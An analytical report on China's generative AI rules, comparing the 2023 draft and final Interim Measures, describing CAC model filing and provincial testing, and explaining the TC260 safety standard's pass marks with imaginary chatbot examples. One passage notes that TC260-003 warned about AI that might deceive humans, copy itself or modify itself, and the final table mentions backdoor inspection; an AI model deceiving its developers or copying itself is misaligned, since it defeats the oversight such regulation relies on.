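The table compares the April draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the July text in *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

| Subject | CAC draft, April | Seven-agency text, July |
|---|---|---|
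| Scope | Services to "the public" in mainland China, in wording that could also take in research | Services to the public in mainland China; research and use not offered to that public are exempt |
| Outputs | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to increase these qualities |
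| Security assessment and algorithm registration | Every service to the public | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| After a violation | Filter the content and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| User identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause; providers sign service agreements with registered users |
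| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Ban removed |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Providers protect all users | Providers protect minors |
| Penalties where higher laws are silent | Warnings and orders to correct, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and orders to correct, then suspension; no fine |
| Promoting the industry | One article supporting innovation in basic technology | Three articles, covering shared computing power, public training data and "tolerant and cautious" supervision |

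The change on truth and accuracy matters most to a developer. A language model learns patterns in text and has no separate way to distinguish true statements from false ones, as Kimball Chen pointed out in the DigiChina collection. Under the draft, a provider would have broken the rule whenever its chatbot invented a court case. Under the July text, the provider is at fault only if it failed to take "effective measures". The rule does not define these measures, and companies had to wait for TC260's technical tests to find out what officials would accept.

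The July text weakened the retraining duty less than Sun and Zeng suggest. They describe it as requiring providers merely to stop, block and remove illegal content, but Article 14 still lists retraining as a way to correct the model. The agencies dropped the three-month deadline and narrowed the trigger from any breach of the Measures to illegal content. They also added a requirement that providers report what they find to the authorities. Companies therefore have more time to fix their models, but regulators may hear of failures they would otherwise have missed.

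Removing the clause on identity checks may not have changed much either. The draft cited the Cybersecurity Law as the basis for checking users' identities, and that law stayed in force. Singer and Sheehan note that the rule on synthetic content also required real-name registration. The CAC may have removed the clause simply because it repeated existing requirements.

The fine in the draft applied only where no higher law provided a penalty, and both texts leave all other violations to those higher laws. The maximum of 100,000 yuan would have been minor for a company of Baidu's size. Dropping the fine is still notable, because in 2021 the final rule on recommendation algorithms had a higher maximum fine than its draft.

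Users lost some protections in the final text. The agencies removed the ban on profiling users and the ban on generating discriminatory content based on a user's race, nationality or sex. They also removed adults from the clause on addiction. They kept the general duty to prevent discrimination and added health to its list of grounds.

The political demands did not soften. The July text still requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and it newly forbids content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 4 now binds people who use generative AI as well as those who provide it. A new Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. The CAC also kept its broad definition of a provider, which includes companies that sell access to a model through a programming interface for others to build on. In April, Helen Toner, a Georgetown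 University researcher then on OpenAI's board, had doubted that such companies could reasonably be held responsible for everything their customers' products generate.

### The exemption for research and internal use

Article 2 of the July text exempts companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Most commentators treat this as the main concession. The size of the concession depends on what the draft had covered, which translators disagreed about.

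In DigiChina's English translation, the draft covered research, development and use, and separately covered services offered to the public. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call this translation misleading. They read the Chinese sentence as covering research only if it led to a service for the public. Toner used the broader reading but noticed that every later article was about providers of products and services, which would seem to leave researchers out. If Sun and Zeng are right, the final text's research exemption clarified the rules for laboratories more than it loosened them.

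The gain was clearer for businesses that wanted AI for their own staff. The draft did not make clear whether "the public" included a company that licensed a chatbot for its employees. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, wrote in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development") that the exemption relieved many companies planning to use generative AI to make their own work more efficient. Sun and Zeng also cite an expert opinion, posted on the CAC's WeChat account, that supported the supply of models from one exempt organisation to another. MERICS lists language models for medical diagnosis and for automating industrial processes among the uses now outside the rule.

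The Interim Measures apply only to services the public can use, a test that has little to do with how much harm a model could do. A developer can train a model of any capability and run it inside the company without an assessment or a filing under the measures. Job applicants ranked by a company's in-house model get no protection, because the company is not offering them a service. State agencies that use AI internally are also unaffected. Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted in May that the draft placed duties only on private companies and left out the government's own use of AI, and the July text did not change this.

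Other laws still apply to exempt organisations. The Personal Information Protection Law covers in-house systems, and the rules on synthetic content and recommendation algorithms apply equally to services for the public and for businesses. A laboratory that hopes to launch a product must also be careful about what training data it uses from the start, because Article 7 holds providers responsible for the data used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model.

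It is harder to tell whether developers who post open-source models online, where anyone can download and modify them, are serving the public or only supplying other developers. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* points out that the Interim Measures give open-source developers no specific guidance, even though these developers usually cannot see what others do with their models.

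### Who asked for which change

Singer and Sheehan describe the reaction to the draft as "unprecedented pushback" from China's AI policy community. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing new wording. The day before the comment period closed, even a state outlet, China Daily (2023), carried a commentary warning of "heavy transaction and social costs".

The best-documented link between a comment and a change in the text concerns the security assessment. The draft required one for every service offered to the public, on the presumption that any chatbot could sway public opinion. Seven Chinese scholars proposed requiring it only for services that really have this capacity, and Article 17 of the July text contains that limit. Sun and Zeng reported the proposal in June, before anyone outside the government had seen the final text. They also recorded doubts among companies and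 lawyers about the duty to guarantee accurate training data, since developers rely on the open internet and on synthetic data. The final text requires only an effort to make the data accurate.

Some evidence on the exemption comes from practitioners. In April, Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan of the law firm Covington & Burling asked whether "the public" meant only consumers. After the final text came out, Duan, Cai and Jin wrote that the exemption incorporated public comments. In its comparison of the two texts (2023), Han Kun mentions that it had published suggestions on the draft. Its lawyers therefore knew the debate at first hand, but they were also judging the success of a campaign they had joined.

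There is less evidence of what companies asked for. Singer and Sheehan report that Baidu quietly lobbied for changes much like those the scholars wanted. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk among those whose views appear to have influenced the revision, but it is unclear which company asked for which clause. Their list also includes research institutes affiliated with the MIIT. This makes it hard to separate public comment from bargaining among agencies, because a ministry can put its own position into a comment that its institute publishes.

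The clearest sign of an agency's influence is a sentence added to Article 2 after the draft, which gives precedence to any other state rules on generative AI in news and publishing, film and television, or artistic creation. This protects the authority of the broadcasting regulator, which had joined as a co-issuer of the text. The July text also cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as one of its legal bases. MOST is the main ministry in charge of that law, and Angela Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, takes the citation as evidence of the ministry's role. The clauses on chips, computing power and public data match the interests of the NDRC, the MIIT and MOST, but this is weak evidence of their influence because almost any clause that favours industry would match those interests too.

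One small change shows how unreliable this kind of matching can be. The draft prohibited companies from using their advantages in data or algorithms for unfair competition, and the July text extended the ban to monopolies. Sheehan had credited similar wording in the rules on recommendation algorithms to the market regulator, which co-signed those rules. But the Interim Measures include this wording even though the market regulator did not sign them.

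No one is known to have advocated several other changes, including those to the three-month deadline, the profiling ban, the protection of adults from addiction and the fines. The Asia Society paper explains that companies would have disliked the deadline because they would have had to adjust models outside their normal development cycle and keep supporting old ones. That gives them a motive, but it does not show that anyone asked for the change or that the CAC acted on such a request.

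### Zhang's argument that the rule is a signal

Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, thinks most readers misunderstand what the Interim Measures are for. She borrows the idea that law has "expressive powers" from the American legal scholar Richard McAdams. Besides threatening punishment, a law informs people about what others think and what the state is likely to do next, and it helps them coordinate.

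She expects this effect to be strong in China. Officials and judges have wide discretion, and their superiors evaluate them on how well they follow current policy, so they look for clues to what the leadership wants. Leaders' speeches and ministries' plans often conflict, but a rule that several agencies have had to agree on is harder to produce and therefore more believable.

On this reading, the changes to the draft matter more than the final rules. The July text covers intellectual property, privacy, competition and ethics, but Zhang finds that it mostly repeats existing law. For example, it bars providers from infringing intellectual property when they train models, but leaves open whether training on copyrighted text is infringement, which companies and authors dispute. She concludes that it gives the public little protection. But investors, who had watched a two-year crackdown wipe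 more than a trillion dollars off the value of Chinese technology firms, now saw the CAC's draft relaxed in public. Regulators and judges saw this too, and she expects them to be lenient with AI companies as a result.

Later that year, the Beijing Internet Court issued a ruling that fits her prediction, recognising copyright in an AI-generated image because of the user's work on the prompts and settings. But this is only one case, and it concerned who owns an output. A lawsuit against a provider for harm would be a better test.

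In *A Red Flag?*, Abiri and Huang (2023) interpret the same rule in nearly the opposite way, as a deliberate decision to slow generative AI down, mainly for domestic political reasons. The revisions fit this interpretation poorly, since a government that wanted a slowdown had little reason to exempt research and drop the retraining deadline.

A stronger objection to Zhang is that the agencies kept the requirement for a security assessment and a filing before the launch of any chatbot that could influence public opinion. Provincial offices of the CAC administer this procedure. Zhang herself calls it a licensing requirement and says no other country had one. She also notes that Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rule took effect. However much Article 3 encouraged companies, they still needed the regulator's permission. The China Project's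 *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats control as the rule's main purpose and attributes the room for development to the revisions.

Zhang can accept much of this, because she describes a two-track approach with strict control of information and light regulation elsewhere. Her account of the change between April and July is persuasive, and the removal of the profiling ban supports her argument about public protection. She is less convincing if "lenient" describes the whole rule, because a start-up building a consumer chatbot faced a barrier that a company automating factories did not. She also admits that a measure labelled "interim" is a weak commitment, since the agencies can tighten it later.

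### Bargaining, new priorities or an opening bid

Zhang writes that the final version "appears to be a compromised product" of intense negotiations between the CAC and other authorities, with the NDRC, the MIIT and MOST as the counterweight. This bargaining explanation is inferred from the signatures, the ministries' known interests and the direction of the changes. The signatures alone prove little, since Sheehan records that the CAC's two earlier drafts gained co-signers in the same way.

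The pattern of concessions is better evidence. The CAC gave way on research, business use, data quality and deadlines, where compliance costs money and the economic ministries have a stake. It kept the political content rules and the assessment of influential services, which are central to its own work. Fragmented authoritarianism predicts roughly this outcome, but so do the other explanations, because any agency under pressure would first concede the points it cares about least.

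Singer and Sheehan put more weight on a change in the leadership's priorities. In their account, Chinese leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. Late 2022 brought the shock of ChatGPT, American controls on chip exports, and protests against Covid lockdowns. The economy grew only 3.1% that year, and by June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3%. After businesses complained, the CAC also moved to loosen its data rules in September 2023, proposing to drop security assessments for most transfers abroad.

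The timing is a difficulty because most of the bad news came before April, and the CAC still published a very strict draft. Singer and Sheehan answer that the regulators at first followed their old control-focused habits. That is believable, but it means one of the Party's most trusted agencies published a major draft out of step with the leadership's priorities. Anyone who thinks the centre now directs policy closely would have to explain how that happened.

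The third possibility is that the CAC asked for more than it wanted and expected to retreat. The closest support for this is a commentary in Asia Times, which disputes that the softer text marked a new direction. It notes that Chinese drafts on AI often change after consultation, and that the CAC had already removed protections against discrimination from the recommendation rules in 2021. It concedes that the generative AI draft was probably weakened more than earlier ones.

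But a habit of softening drafts does not show that regulators plan to do so, and the 2021 revision also made some clauses stricter. Haste is enough to explain the unworkable clauses. The Asia Society paper calls the April draft a "makeshift effort" to assert control while companies were rushing into the market. Officials in a hurry could easily have taken a truthfulness requirement from older online content rules and applied it to a technology that cannot meet it.

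The opening-bid explanation has the least evidence of the three. The other two can both be true. Worries about growth would have strengthened the economic ministries' bargaining position, and the scholars' published proposals gave the drafters wording they could use.

The version that the CAC approved on 23 May would help distinguish between these explanations. If it already contained the exemption and the softer duties, the CAC made most of the concessions before the other agencies formally signed, which would suggest that it was responding to public comments, informal talks between ministries or instructions from above. If the text changed in the next seven weeks, the six co-signers are the most likely cause. The ministries' unpublished comments and any order to the CAC from Xi's cyberspace commission would be more conclusive.

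Outsiders can test explanations for the 2023 changes against later rules. If the leadership's priorities drove the changes, CAC drafts should soften less when leaders feel confident about Chinese technology and the economy, and it should matter little which agencies co-sign. If bargaining drove them, drafts should soften mainly when economic ministries co-sign, whether or not leaders feel confident. If the CAC habitually starts with stricter terms than it expects to keep, its drafts should soften every time, even when it issues the final rule alone.

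## Registering algorithms and approving models: the work of provincial offices

A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot built on its own model needs two numbers from the CAC. It gets one through algorithm registration, which dates from the 2022 Provisions, by describing its algorithm on a CAC website. It gets the other through model filing, which began under the Interim Measures, after officials have tested the model. Officials call both procedures *beian*, so the published figures are easy to confuse. A lighter procedure, *dengji*, covers products that run on another company's approved model without altering it. It can be called "API registration" because most of these products reach the model through a programming interface, or API.

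Two guides describe the steps in detail. One is the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* ("Guangzhou Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large Model Filing and Registration"). The other, by a legal-research team in Beijing, is *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* ("Compliance Filing Guide for Generative AI Services", 2026), which has no official standing but covers more provinces.

| | Algorithm registration | Model filing | API registration |
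|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Algorithms that recommend, rank, search, filter, dispatch or generate, if they could sway the public | Public generative AI services whose provider trained or fine-tuned the model | Public services that use an approved model unchanged |
| Where the company applies | National website | Provincial CAC office | Provincial CAC office |
| Main papers | Self-assessment, statement of responsibilities, summary for publication | Safety assessment, user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions | Proof of which approved model it uses, user agreement, blocked keywords, test questions |
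| Who examines it | Officials check the papers online | The province tests the model, then the CAC in Beijing tests it again | The province tests the service |

Algorithm registration has a firmer legal basis than model approval. Article 24 of the Provisions lists what a company must submit within ten working days of launch. The rule on synthetic content extended this duty to generative algorithms. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), three Han Kun lawyers, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that this rule covers firms supplying the technology as well as those offering the service.

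Model filing has much less basis in published rules. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires the security assessment and the algorithm registration but does not mention a provincial test or a separate approval number. Officials added those in practice, and a company that disagrees with a provincial tester has little published procedure to cite.

### What the algorithm registry shows

The most thorough study of the registry is *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares it with the British government's register of the algorithms its own departments use. For China, Pi, Li and Singh read 17 official documents, including the rules, the user manual and the self-assessment templates, and analysed the lists of registered algorithms that the CAC has released since August 2022. The CAC publishes these lists as Word files with no search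 page, so anyone who wants to study the whole registry has to download and combine them.

By November 2025 the lists held 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other entities. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. About 87% of the entries were for generative AI. Most of these were services for end users, and the rest came from firms providing the technology to business customers.

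Some 76% of the entities had a single entry. Pi and colleagues take this as a sign that most participants are small, but that inference is shaky because the number of entries is a poor guide to what a company can build. DeepSeek, for example, had only two entries in the same data.

The CAC learns far more from a registration than the public does. Companies describe their data sources, model architecture, risk controls and monthly active users. The published entry gives the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, its purpose and a number. By contrast, British departments publish long descriptions of their tools, but no regulator verifies them and a department that fails to register faces no penalty.

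Pi and colleagues call the Chinese system pre-market approval. The term fits model filing better than algorithm registration, for which companies have ten days after launch. They also find that the offline part of model filing, in which a company repeatedly consults its local CAC office and undergoes tests, has no explicit legal basis. They doubt whether officials can fully verify the technical material companies submit. That doubt is reasonable, but the study relies on documents and registry entries, and they acknowledge that they could not observe how officials check a submission.

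### One chatbot's route to approval

An imaginary start-up in Guangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public. Registering the algorithm is mostly paperwork. An employee opens an account on the CAC's website, enters the company's licence and the name of the person responsible for algorithm safety, and describes the model, its data and its risks. The employee then links the algorithm to the product that uses it and uploads the self-assessment.

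For the model filing, the company must deal with the Guangdong provincial CAC office. According to the compliance guide, the office starts with an on-site test. Two or three people from the company's product, compliance and algorithm teams attend, preferably with slides about the company and the model. The office hands over the forms only after the model passes.

On the application form, the company states what the chatbot does, whom it is for, and whether anyone will use it for sensitive purposes such as medical information or psychological counselling. The company also states whether it started from an already approved model and where its training data came from. It submits the form with a safety assessment, the user agreement, the rules that data labellers followed, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Guangdong expects at least 10,000 keywords covering 17 types of risk.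 The company first runs the test questions itself and checks the results against pass marks in a TC260 standard.

It also hands over twenty test accounts, ten with the usual safety filters and ten without. The unfiltered accounts presumably let testers see whether the model itself refuses to answer forbidden questions or relies on a filter to block its answers.

The provincial office checks the paperwork, tests the chatbot and sends back anything it wants changed. Once satisfied, it forwards the application to the CAC in Beijing. The CAC has experts review the material, tests the model again and asks other authorities for their views, including the MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. Agencies could therefore keep bargaining over individual approvals long after they have agreed on the text of the rule, though how often a ministry objects is not public.

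If the CAC approves the chatbot, it adds the service to its public list and issues a filing number, which the company must display to users. If the CAC refuses, the company has to file again. The compliance guide suggests allowing five months to prepare the data, train the model and adjust it before filing. A test version open to the general public also counts as a public service, so a start-up cannot avoid the procedure by calling its launch a trial.

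### When the model changes

Pi and colleagues report that providers must notify the authorities within ten working days if the information they filed changes. The compliance guide classes an unreported major change as "fake filing", alongside forged papers, and warns that the authorities may treat it as a serious offence. But the guide does not define a major change. A new version of a chatbot may answer quite differently from the one officials tested, even if its name and purpose stay the same.

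Official figures suggest that few updates lead to a new entry. According to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 133 services completed model filing in September and October 2026, while only one existing filing changed. Developers update their models far more often. Either most updates fall below the threshold, or companies do not report them, or officials handle them without publishing anything. Adding new devices does seem to count. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed by Yicai in *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

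At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed model filing and 435 had completed API registration, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals were 1,245 and 955. In ten months, filings grew by two thirds and API registrations more than doubled.

The lighter procedure makes sense if the approved model behaves the same way in every product. It may not, because a company can change a chatbot's behaviour considerably through its instructions or the documents it lets the chatbot consult. The provincial test of each service should catch some of these changes. Sources disagree on who makes the final decision. The CAC describes API registration as the work of local offices, whereas the compliance guide says the province reports to Beijing before the service receives its number.

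### Models anyone can download

The Interim Measures mainly concern services to the public, as *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) also notes, so the approval system applies to an open model when a company offers the Chinese public a service built on it.

That company's obligations depend on whether it changed the model. If it fine-tuned the model (trained it further on its own data), it needs a full model filing, even if the original developer already has one. If it left an approved model unchanged, API registration may be enough. The CAC's wording covers products that use an approved model "through an API or other means", which could include a copy on the company's own servers.

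Foreign open models are riskier for a Chinese company to build on. The compliance guide lists building a service on an unfiled foreign model as a common mistake. It recommends choosing an approved base model and asking the supplier for proof of approval. This gives Chinese developers a commercial reason to seek approval for their open models, even where posting the model files online may not require it.

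The filing system extends beyond providers' own servers to generative AI services that run on phones. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven such services, as the law firm Merits & Tree reported in *人工智能月刊* (2026). Three more followed in September and October. A known company distributes each of these models and can be held responsible for it. But someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately has nothing to file, and the original developer has no practical way to filter or correct that copy's answers.

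### What local governments gain from approvals

Many cities and districts pay companies for completing these procedures. Pi and colleagues cite a Shenzhen subsidy of up to 1 million yuan per algorithm. According to the compliance guide, the subsidy comes from one district, Nanshan, which pays each company at most 5 million yuan a year. Nanshan pays it for registering a synthetic-content algorithm, the easier online procedure. Zhuhai, in the same province, pays up to 20,000 yuan for the same registration and up to 250,000 yuan for filing a model.

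Other places pay more for model filing, the harder task, than for algorithm registration. Haizhu district in Guangzhou offers up to 1 million yuan for a company's first model filing and 200,000 for its first algorithm registration, according to the text published by the news site Laoyaoba. Hangzhou bases its payment on the cost of testing the model, up to 500,000 yuan. Shanghai's Xuhui district offers a company up to 5 million yuan in total, covering API registrations as well as filings.

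Approval also brings cheaper computing power and easier sales. A draft Zhuhai policy of March 2025 proposed paying up to 60% of computing costs for companies that had completed an algorithm registration or model filing, and up to 50% for those that had not. The Shenzhen industry and information technology bureau gives "model vouchers" to companies that buy AI services, but only if the model behind the service has a CAC filing.

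Local governments treat the totals as an achievement. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported that the capital had over 200 approved models in January, 30% of the national total. The next month, city officials said that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two and had helped 54 models complete the process, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). It is unclear whether the filing time is measured from a company's first phone call or from when it receives the forms. This could matter a great deal in Beijing, where companies wait in a queue and take an on-site test before they get the main form.

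Guangdong had 266 approved services by 24 November 2026, roughly a fifth of the national total (Yicai, *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026). Beijing had 352 API registrations by 19 November (Jiemian, *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), and Shanghai had 211 in early August (TechNode, *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211*, 2026). These differences mostly reflect where AI companies are located. Judging which office is quicker or more lenient would require knowing how many applications each received and how long each application took.

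The district that pays a subsidy usually doesn't review the model, but the roles are not entirely separate. Shanghai's CAC office, which tests companies' chatbots, also co-issued the city's 2023 plan to promote large models. The plan promised companies regular contact and guidance on compliance.

### Services that skipped approval

In the published cases, penalties for launching without approval have mostly been mild. In Zhejiang, a company ran a face-swapping app for photos and videos without completing the required security assessment, and the authorities had the app taken down. The CAC publicised the case in September 2025 without naming the company. In Jiangsu, almost two years after the Interim Measures took effect, officials found 50 websites and 42 apps offering generative AI without a filing or API registration, and gave their operators a deadline to complete one.

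Shanghai went further against three websites that had switched their AI functions back on without passing a security assessment, after officials ordered them switched off. The city's CAC office opened penalty proceedings, its first under the Interim Measures, according to the compliance guide, which does not give the resulting sanction. The case was part of a national clean-up drive in which the city also took down about 2,700 AI agents (TechNode, *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms*, 2025). Unregistered services were only one of the drive's six targets, so the figure does not measure how many agents had skipped approval.

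Chongqing regulators penalised four AI providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*. A separate case in the city's Rongchang district involved failures that a filing is supposed to prevent. The operator had no proper security or content-moderation system, and its chatbot produced banned material (MLex, *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content*, 2025).

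Enforcement is mild partly because the agencies dropped the fine from the Interim Measures. Officials also need fines less where app stores screen apps. Pi and colleagues report that some stores now refuse new apps without an algorithm registration number. A website can go online without an app store, which may help explain why the three Shanghai sites could simply switch their AI functions back on.

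### Do provincial offices loosen the rule?

Before launch, local discretion seems to make the rule stricter. Companies in Beijing and Guangdong must pass on-site tests before they get the filing forms, although the Interim Measures do not require these tests. Some provinces ask for more than the usual 10,000 keywords. Zhejiang reviews a test account and an electronic copy of the papers before it accepts the stamped set. The compliance guide lists ignoring such local differences as a common mistake among companies. Provincial officials have good reason to be careful, since their superiors may blame them if a chatbot they passed produces a politically embarrassing answer, while a start-up that loses two months can make much less trouble for them.

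Discretion probably weakens the rule where officials cannot see what a company does, for example with its training data. The guide's list of common mistakes also includes safety assessments with little substance and inaccurate statements about data sources. CSET's translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the 2025 national standard behind these assessments, doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures when Chinese firms compete so fiercely and change their models so quickly. This is close to what O'Brien and Li's work on village officials would predict.

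The subsidies make approval a tool of industrial policy, but they do not necessarily lower the standard. A province cannot complete a model filing by itself, because the central CAC tests the model again. A local government that wants more approvals therefore gains more from preparing its companies well than from forwarding weak applications. Beijing's one-on-one guidance is consistent with this incentive, although an office that coaches an applicant for weeks may find it harder to reject it.

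API registration is a better place to look for leniency, because local offices handle most of the process and some districts pay for successful registrations. Beijing's CAC office announced 106 new registrations at once in November 2026. The number may reflect a boom in products built on approved models, a backlog, or easier tests. The CAC publishes only the services that pass, so outsiders cannot compare how many applications each province rejects, or how many it forwards that the national CAC later refuses.

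## The safety standard used to test chatbots

In the technical document TC260-003, released on 29 February 2024, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 specified numerical criteria for the "effective measures" that the Interim Measures require. The document lists 31 kinds of unacceptable content and sets pass marks for training data, answers and refusals. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, it gives a clear standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures.

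A revised version became the recommended national standard GB/T 45654. The market regulator and the Standardization Administration issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect that November. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published English texts of the two documents as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The test numbers are nearly the same in both documents.

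### The tests

The first tests concern training data. A company samples each source, such as a website, and may not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collecting. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole body of training data, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software also scans at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

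The company must build its own test materials. It needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, including at least 200 for each of eight mainly political risks and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total only 2,500 keywords, so the company chooses most of the library itself. The main question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each of those 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14.

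The company tests the model on at least 1,000 questions from the bank. Staff judge the answers, and at least 90% must contain none of the 31 risks. The company repeats the test using software to judge the answers. The pass mark applies to the model's output before any filter changes it.

Two smaller banks, each with at least 500 questions, are used to test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the same 17 risks. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The company draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

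GB/T 45654 sets no general pass mark for factual accuracy. Developers must use technical measures to reduce errors, but an assessor checks only that their technical plans include such measures, so the standard is hardly more exact here than the Interim Measures. Its rules on privacy settings are much more exact. Users must be able to stop a company from training on what they type, and the suggested maximum for reaching that setting is four clicks from the main screen. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms set no click limit for the switches they required.

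### A model that passes and a model that fails

The table gives results for two imaginary chatbots. The developer of Chatbot B was very cautious and trained it to decline almost any question that mentions a political leader.

| Test | Pass mark | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 training items, read by staff | At least 96% clean | 3,880 (97%) | 3,920 (98%) |
| 10% of training data, scanned by software | At least 98% clean | 98.5% | 99% |
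| 1,000 answers, judged by staff | At least 90% clean | 921 (92.1%) | 968 (96.8%) |
| 1,000 answers, judged by software | At least 90% clean | 934 (93.4%) | 975 (97.5%) |
| 300 questions to refuse | At least 95% refused | 288 (96%) | 298 (99.3%) |
| 300 questions to answer | At most 5% refused | 11 (3.7%) | 27 (9%) |

Chatbot A passes. Chatbot B does better on the first five tests but fails the last, because it refuses 27 harmless questions when the limit is 15. Its developer would have to make it answer more questions about Chinese politics without letting it say anything forbidden.

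Chance can decide whether a model close to a pass mark passes. For a score of 90% on 1,000 randomly drawn questions, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points. A model that answers acceptably 89% of the time has about a 17% chance of passing one such test, and a model at 91% has about a 12% chance of failing it. The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions, so the margin for a score of 95% is about 2.5 points. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions would pass about one time in ten. The margin for the 4,000 training items is only about 0.6 points.

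An overall score can also hide complete failure on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on separatism, a draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5%. In the refusal test, about 12 of the 300 questions would concern separatism. A model that answered all 12 and refused the other questions would score 96% and pass.

A larger weakness is that the company writes the questions. Random sampling measures how well the model handles the company's question bank, which may be easier than what users or inspectors will ask. GB/T 45654 also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, but does not require them to keep those questions out of the final assessment. The officials' own tests are therefore an important safeguard. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams have audited companies,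 focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions, so a chatbot that failed every question on separatism would probably not pass.

### What the 31 risks cover

The eight risks in the first group are violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, but also terrorism, pornography and false information. The nine risks in the second group are kinds of discrimination.

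The standard addresses harm to users and other individuals mainly in the last two groups. One lists seven harms to people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The other lists two failures, badly wrong answers and unhelpful ones, that matter in services such as medical advice and counselling. A separate group covers five commercial offences, such as copyright infringement and unfair competition.

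The standard requires more test questions on the first two groups of risks than on the rest. A question bank must contain at least 400 questions on the first group and 450 on discrimination, but only 280 on the other 14 risks combined. The keyword library and the bank of questions to refuse need to cover only the first two groups. A chatbot could lose points in the main test for giving dangerous health advice, but the refusal test does not have to cover such advice.

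None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon. Instructions for an attack might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but an assessor judges only whether an answer contains forbidden content. The assessor does not measure how much the model could help a skilled attacker or whether it would deceive its developers.

Outside its list of risks, TC260-003 did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests for these dangers, and the warning is missing from the national standard. TC260 has dealt with severe risks in separate frameworks.

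### Changes between versions

The list of risks hardly changed. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), a translation of the version TC260 published that October, already has all 31 risks, in the same five groups, and the same pass marks. TC260 changed the surrounding text much more between that version and the draft national standard in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024).

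| Subject | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft national standard, May 2024 | GB/T 45654, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 risks | Part of the requirements | Part of the requirements | For reference | For reference |
| 90% pass mark for answers | Main text | Main text | For reference | Main text |
| Errors in answers | Not allowed | Technical measures to reduce them | Technical measures to reduce them | Technical measures to reduce them |
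| Building on an unfiled model | Banned | Banned | No clause | No clause |
| Training on information blocked under Chinese law | Banned | Banned | No clause | No clause |
| Important model updates | Assess again and file again | Assess again in-house | Assess again in-house | Assess again in-house |
| Warning about dangerous capabilities | None | Included, without a test | None | None |
| Security of chip supply | No clause | Company must assess it | Company must assess it | No clause |
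| Inspecting the model for backdoors | No clause | No clause | No clause | Required regularly |

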